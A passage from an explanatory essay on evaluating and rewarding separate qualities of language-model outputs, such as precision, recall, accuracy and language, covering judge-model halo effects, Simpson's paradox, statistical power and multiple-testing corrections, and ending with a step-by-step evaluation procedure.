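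Making one reward conditional on another also can't fix a faulty reward. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a system that multiplied its correctness and faithfulness rewards to make one conditional on the other. In one version, 64.4% of the answers were in Chinese, although all the training data was in English. The faithfulness checker worked in English and was less likely to flag a contradiction in Chinese answers.

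### Precision, recall or both in captions

In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) directly tested accuracy and completeness as separate rewards. They started from one supervised model and changed only the reward. A judge model split each caption into claims, checked them against the video and matched the true ones to claims in a reference caption.

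In the full method, true claims that match the reference earn full credit. Other true claims earn half credit, with a cap that stops the policy from raising its recall by adding minor details. Precision has 70% of the weight and recall 30%. The table gives results on DREAM-1K, which compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description. For VCapsBench, it gives the share of questions that the captions covered.

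| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 77.5 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 77.3 |
| Precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 77.8 |
| Recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 78.5 |
| Both, without the credit rules | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 78.0 |
| Both, full method | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 | 78.6 |

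Rewarding precision alone lowered recall by about four points, and rewarding recall alone missed much of the possible gain in precision. The full method gave the best F1, and its precision was higher than with the precision reward alone. Gao and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but the credit rules seem to matter, since using both rewards without them brought a much smaller gain.

Even the full method lost 2.5 points of recall compared with the supervised model, but its coverage on the second test rose by about a point. Whether completeness suffered therefore depends on the test. The researchers say that computing costs limited the number of runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

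*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on still images. On pictures containing text, a correctness reward alone raised the correctness score from 82.3 to 83.6 but cut completeness from 50.2 to 40.5. With both rewards, correctness reached 83.1 and completeness 55.3, so the starting model evidently had room to improve on both. The completeness reward had only 5% of the weight. The researchers chose that weight because hallucinations were rare, so it is weak evidence of how much they valued completeness.

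### Adding a reward for the user's language

A language model that serves many countries has more qualities to protect. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained two versions of a model for English and eight Indian languages. The first version's rewards covered mathematics, structured data, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions, with nothing about the language of the answer. The second version added instructions in Indian languages, which it scored with

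task score + 0.3 × share of words in the right script − 0.3 × repetition

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | No language reward | Language reward and tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in Indian-language passages | 18.8% | 12.9% | 32.0% |
| Following instructions in Hindi | 52.7% | 50.6% | 72.3% |
| Mathematics | 48.7% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
| Programming | 51.4% | 61.3% | 48.2% |
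| Professional and academic knowledge | 66.7% | 77.3% | 63.3% |

The first version of the model, trained without a language reward, became much better at mathematics, but the share of its answers in English to questions about Indian-language passages rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The second version recovered the lost ability but did much worse than the first at programming and on the knowledge test. The two versions' averages over all tests were nearly identical, so someone comparing only those averages would have thought the choice between them hardly mattered.

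The differences between the two versions can't all be attributed to the language reward, because the second version also used different tasks and training settings, and each version had only one main run. Even the quality that the reward measured most directly declined on one set of translated instructions, where the share of output in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%.

Raj and colleagues next trained the second version mainly on a judge model's ratings of complete answers. The judge could therefore have penalized the model for getting worse at finding answers in passages. Yet the F1 score on that task fell from 50.4 to 17.7 in 20 training steps. A reward can cover a behaviour without being strong enough to preserve it. The researchers brought the score back up to 47.1 by training the model to imitate its earlier version.

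### Who sets the weights?

Separate rewards keep the trade-off but let developers see and adjust it. In a single preference reward, the weights are implicit in the labelers' choices. When the rewards are separate, the developer has to set the weights explicitly and can measure how much each quality falls as a result.

The weights are a poor way to state priorities, though. Wu and colleagues score relevance several times per answer and completeness once, so equal weights don't give them equal influence. Raising a quality's weight can even lower its score. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward that gave correct syntax 60% of the weight produced a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 for the unweighted reward. It is safer to decide which results are acceptable, such as no loss of accuracy from the starting model, and then adjust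 the weights until the separate scores meet that standard.

Developers can find out which balances are possible, but the best one depends on who will use the model. Offering several models, as Zhou and colleagues propose, lets users or the organizations that serve them decide. *Rewarded soups* presents this partly as a way to limit a few individuals' influence on everyone's AI systems.

Users can judge how long or detailed an answer should be because they can see the result. They often don't notice when an answer has become less accurate, so developers should set a minimum for accuracy and let users adjust the balance as long as accuracy doesn't fall below it.

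## How far can the separate scores be trusted?

A minimum accuracy score protects users only if the score measures accuracy. Both people and judge models have difficulty scoring one quality independently of the others. Even good scores can mislead when a study averages them carelessly or has too few of them.

### One impression, many scores

The first problem is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920: a rater's general impression of a person colours the rating of each separate trait. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives figures for one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, in which intelligence correlated 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related.

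People who evaluate text, such as the crowdworkers who found extra factual errors in misplaced answers, do the same. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators reduced several criteria to a few intuitive judgments and treated length and the number of references as signs of quality.

The halo effect can hide exactly the losses that disaggregated evaluation is meant to find. Suppose a rater's accuracy score moves by 0.7 points for each point of true accuracy and by 0.3 for each point of general impression (invented weights). If training lowers accuracy by 0.5 points but makes the answers one point more impressive, the accuracy score changes by

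−0.5 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = −0.05

and nine-tenths of the loss has vanished. A score that falls while the overall rating rises is therefore stronger evidence than a set of scores that all rise together. When Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave the trained summarizers higher marks for every quality, some of those gains may have been spillover.

Judge models' scores are also correlated with one another. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reported that judges' style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and found rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of qualities. These correlations don't prove a halo effect, because a better model may truly be better at all five.

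In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to remove real differences in quality before measuring halo. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five skills, and a statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the skill's difficulty. The average correlation between the prediction errors for different skills ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, depending on the judge. On two sets of English essays that trained people had also scored, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. These figures depend heavily on the method, since correlations for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

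Scoring each skill in a separate call is a simple partial remedy. When six of the judges did this instead of scoring all five skills at once, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli added this test after the planned study, so it is worth repeating on other kinds of text.

### Does the judge notice the right thing?

A judge that scores one quality at a time may still be measuring something else. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 health conversations fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so the verdict should have reversed too. It did in only 16.8% of cases for responses from a Gemma model and 32.2% for responses from a Llama model. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but probably not most.

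Another test is to deliberately damage one quality and see which scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of targeted edit and found that the judge models of the time confused the criteria. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on edited scientific claims, with people deciding which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. The judges' thresholds were set so that they kept their verdict after about 94.5% of the harmless edits, but they changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. Their detection rate was about 12 percentage points higher for edits that made a claim cover more cases than for edits that made it more certain. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a score measures the quality it is named after.

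Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that their scores are correct, unless people have verified a sample of the verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

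Scores from different judges aren't comparable either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching the judge model could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. When Sunkavalli updated the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays dropped by 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who updated the judge between two versions of a policy could mistake the change in judge for a large fall in the policy's quality.

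### When averaging reverses a relationship

*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) shows that two long-held views that seem incompatible can both be right. Some translation researchers say that accuracy and fluency rise and fall together so closely that raters can hardly tell them apart, while others say that a translator has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Both can be right because of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole collection disappears or reverses within its parts.

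In this invented example, each of two sentences has a literal and a free translation, scored out of 25:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, literal | 25 | 23 |
| Easy sentence, free | 23 | 25 |
| Hard sentence, literal | 17 | 15 |
| Hard sentence, free | 15 | 17 |

Across all four translations, the correlation between accuracy and fluency is 0.88, because the easy sentence gets high scores for both, but within each sentence it is −1. A system that switches from literal to free translations loses two points of accuracy on each sentence.

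The real data have the same pattern. In a large collection of machine translations whose errors people had marked, the correlation between accuracy and fluency was 0.392 overall but negative for most source sentences. In a second collection, of translations by learners, it was close to zero overall and again negative for most source sentences. One example is "I issued you a refund of the book." The German version that uses the ordinary word for "gave" scores 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency, while a version with the exact verb in a formal past tense scores 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency.

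Lim and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula from probability theory. If x is the source and y a translation, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The first factor on the right stands for accuracy (how well the source can be recovered from the translation) and the second for fluency (how likely the text is in the target language). A competent translator considers only candidates for which the product is high. If the product is about the same for all of them, a candidate with a higher value for one factor must have a lower value for the other. These probabilities match human ratings only loosely, so the formula explains why a trade-off is likely but doesn't predict which sentences will have one.

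A policy chooses among possible outputs for a given prompt, so the relationship within prompts is what matters in training. A developer who looked only at the correlation of 0.392 might decide that one score was enough. The organizers of the main annual machine translation competition merged the two qualities into one human score, and Lim and colleagues suggest separating them again.

Averages can also mislead when a component counts only some of the outputs. Suppose a model that used to decline most hard questions starts answering them:

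| Questions | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 of 50 (90%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Hard | 5 of 10 (50%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All | 50 of 60 (83%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Accuracy rises on both kinds of question but falls overall, because hard questions now make up half of the answers instead of a sixth. The overall drop still matters, since users now get 24 wrong answers instead of 10. But it happens because the model is less cautious about answering hard questions, and a developer who saw only the bottom row would look for the fault in the wrong place.

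### How many outputs does it take?

A study large enough to confirm a headline gain can be far too small to detect the loss behind it. Suppose people truly prefer a new model's answers 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that this differs from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, a study needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194 comparisons

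The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance (the study's power), and 0.1 is the difference to detect.

Now suppose that the share of accurate outputs falls from 90% to 86%. With independent samples from the old and new models, detecting the fall takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030 outputs per model

Most of the increase comes from the smaller difference. The number of outputs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference 2.5 times smaller needs about six times as many.

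With only 194 outputs per model, the study would have a 23% chance of detecting the fall. It could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 90% to about 80%. If it measured exactly 90% and 86%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 2.5. The study could then correctly report "no significant change in accuracy", but this would not tell readers whether accuracy had fallen. Several of the human evaluations of summaries, captions and answers described earlier used between 50 and 200 outputs.

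Using the same prompts for both models helps, because only the prompts on which they differ carry information about the change. If the new model gets 6% of the prompts wrong that the old one got right, and 2% right that the old one got wrong, accuracy still falls by four points. The number of prompts needed is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.08 / 0.04² ≈ 390

where 0.08 is the share of prompts on which exactly one model is right.

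These calculations assume that the scores are correct, but judge models add noise of their own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed when a judge repeated them at a setting that allows some randomness. Repeating each judgment and averaging the results removes most of this noise but does not remove consistent bias.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a kind of noise that more prompts can't remove. Nine judge models graded the answers of dozens of systems from 0 to 5. The error in a system's score has a variance of

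A / (number of prompts) + B / (number of judges)

plus terms that shrink as either number grows. A reflects how much a system's performance varies from prompt to prompt, and B how much the judges disagree about which systems are better. With one judge, B stays at full size however many prompts the study uses. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, the smallest detectable differences were between 0.41 and 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements in published papers was 0.28. The panel included an old judge and a deliberately weak one, which makes B look larger than it would be for a panel of current models.

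B almost disappeared when the judges chose between two answers instead of grading each alone, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for that. Anand tested only overall quality, so it is not yet known whether choices about a single quality, such as which answer is more accurate, are equally steady.

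### False alarms

The more qualities a developer scores, the more likely it is that at least one will seem to fall by chance. Suppose training changes none of ten qualities, and the developer runs an independent two-sided test on each at the 5% level. The chance that at least one quality seems to fall significantly is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The chance of at least one significant change in either direction is 40%.

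The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value of 0.5% or less. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's accuracy with that of the language models 27 times, eight differences were significant before Holm's correction and four afterwards.

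Such corrections make real losses easier to miss. At the 0.5% level, detecting the fall from 90% to 86% takes about 1,750 outputs per model instead of 1,030. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, overlooking a loss of accuracy may be worse than investigating a false alarm. In that case, it makes more sense to flag every apparent fall at the ordinary 5% level and test the flagged qualities again on new prompts. The chance that any of ten unchanged qualities seems to fall both times is about 0.6%.

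### What goes on the list?

The choice of components can change who ranks first. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the THumB protocol, which scores a caption's precision and recall from 1 to 5, averages the two, and subtracts penalties for poor fluency, wordiness and language that isn't inclusive. Four of the researchers scored captions for 500 COCO photographs without being told who or what had written them.

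| Captions by | Precision | Recall | Total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

CIDEr ranks human-written captions fourth out of five, and they were in 250th place on the public COCO leaderboard. THumB ranks them first. A single human grade might have corrected the ranking too, but the separate scores show that the human captions' largest lead is in recall. For a picture of a burst fire hydrant, the human caption mentions the rainbow in the spray. Two model captions that leave it out have higher CIDEr scores. Human captions lead on both precision and recall, so they stay ahead however a reader weights the two.

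The protocol has a rule against one form of spillover between scores. If a caption calls an otter a dog, the rater deducts points for precision, then scores recall as if the caption had said "otter". Without this rule, a single error would lower both scores, and a vague caption that avoids errors would look better than it should.

A fixed list goes out of date, however. Kasai and colleagues at first scored fluency from 1 to 5 as well, but modern captions were so fluent that they reduced it to a penalty, which averaged about 0.01 points. Only two captions lost points for wordiness, both written by people, though the researchers expected it to matter more for future models, as it soon did. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of captions that averaged more than 100 words, and its definition of fluency covers redundancy and unnecessary phrases. Fluency was still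 harder to score than the other two qualities, and human performance on the benchmark was much lower for it (a rank correlation of about 0.24 with the collected judgments, compared with 0.47 to 0.56).

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models given a list of criteria tend to overlook faults that the list doesn't mention. Adding criteria is only a partial solution because, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), each new criterion creates more ways for the criteria to interfere with each other.

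An overall rating is still useful as a check on the list of components. If the components rise and the overall rating falls, as in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the list is probably missing something important. Regression offers another check by estimating how much of the variation in the overall rating the components explain. In the study by Feuer and colleagues, the five qualities left 26% of the variation unexplained in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and up to about 90% in those of a version of DeepSeek-R1. The unexplained part may be noise or a quality that nobody listed, and reading the outputs is the most direct way to find out which.

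### A procedure for a sound evaluation

1. Before seeing any results, list the qualities that users need, including those that pull against each other, such as precision and recall. Write down what each score means and which quality each kind of mistake counts against.
2. Decide which losses would block a release and how large they would have to be. Calculate the number of outputs from the smallest of these losses, not from the expected headline gain.
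3. Have the old and new models answer the same prompts, and hide from raters which model wrote what.
4. Plant defects that damage one quality at a time. Replace or retrain any rater or judge whose scores for that quality don't fall, or whose other scores fall as well.
5. Score each quality in a separate pass, with the source or an answer key for accuracy. Use the same version of the judge for both models, show pairs in both orders, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. Let different raters give the overall rating, without the list.
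6. Compare the models prompt by prompt. Report the change in every quality with its confidence interval, along with the length of the outputs and the share of prompts that each model declined, and split the results by type of prompt.
7. Test every apparent loss again on new prompts, and read some of the highest-rated outputs for faults that no score covers.
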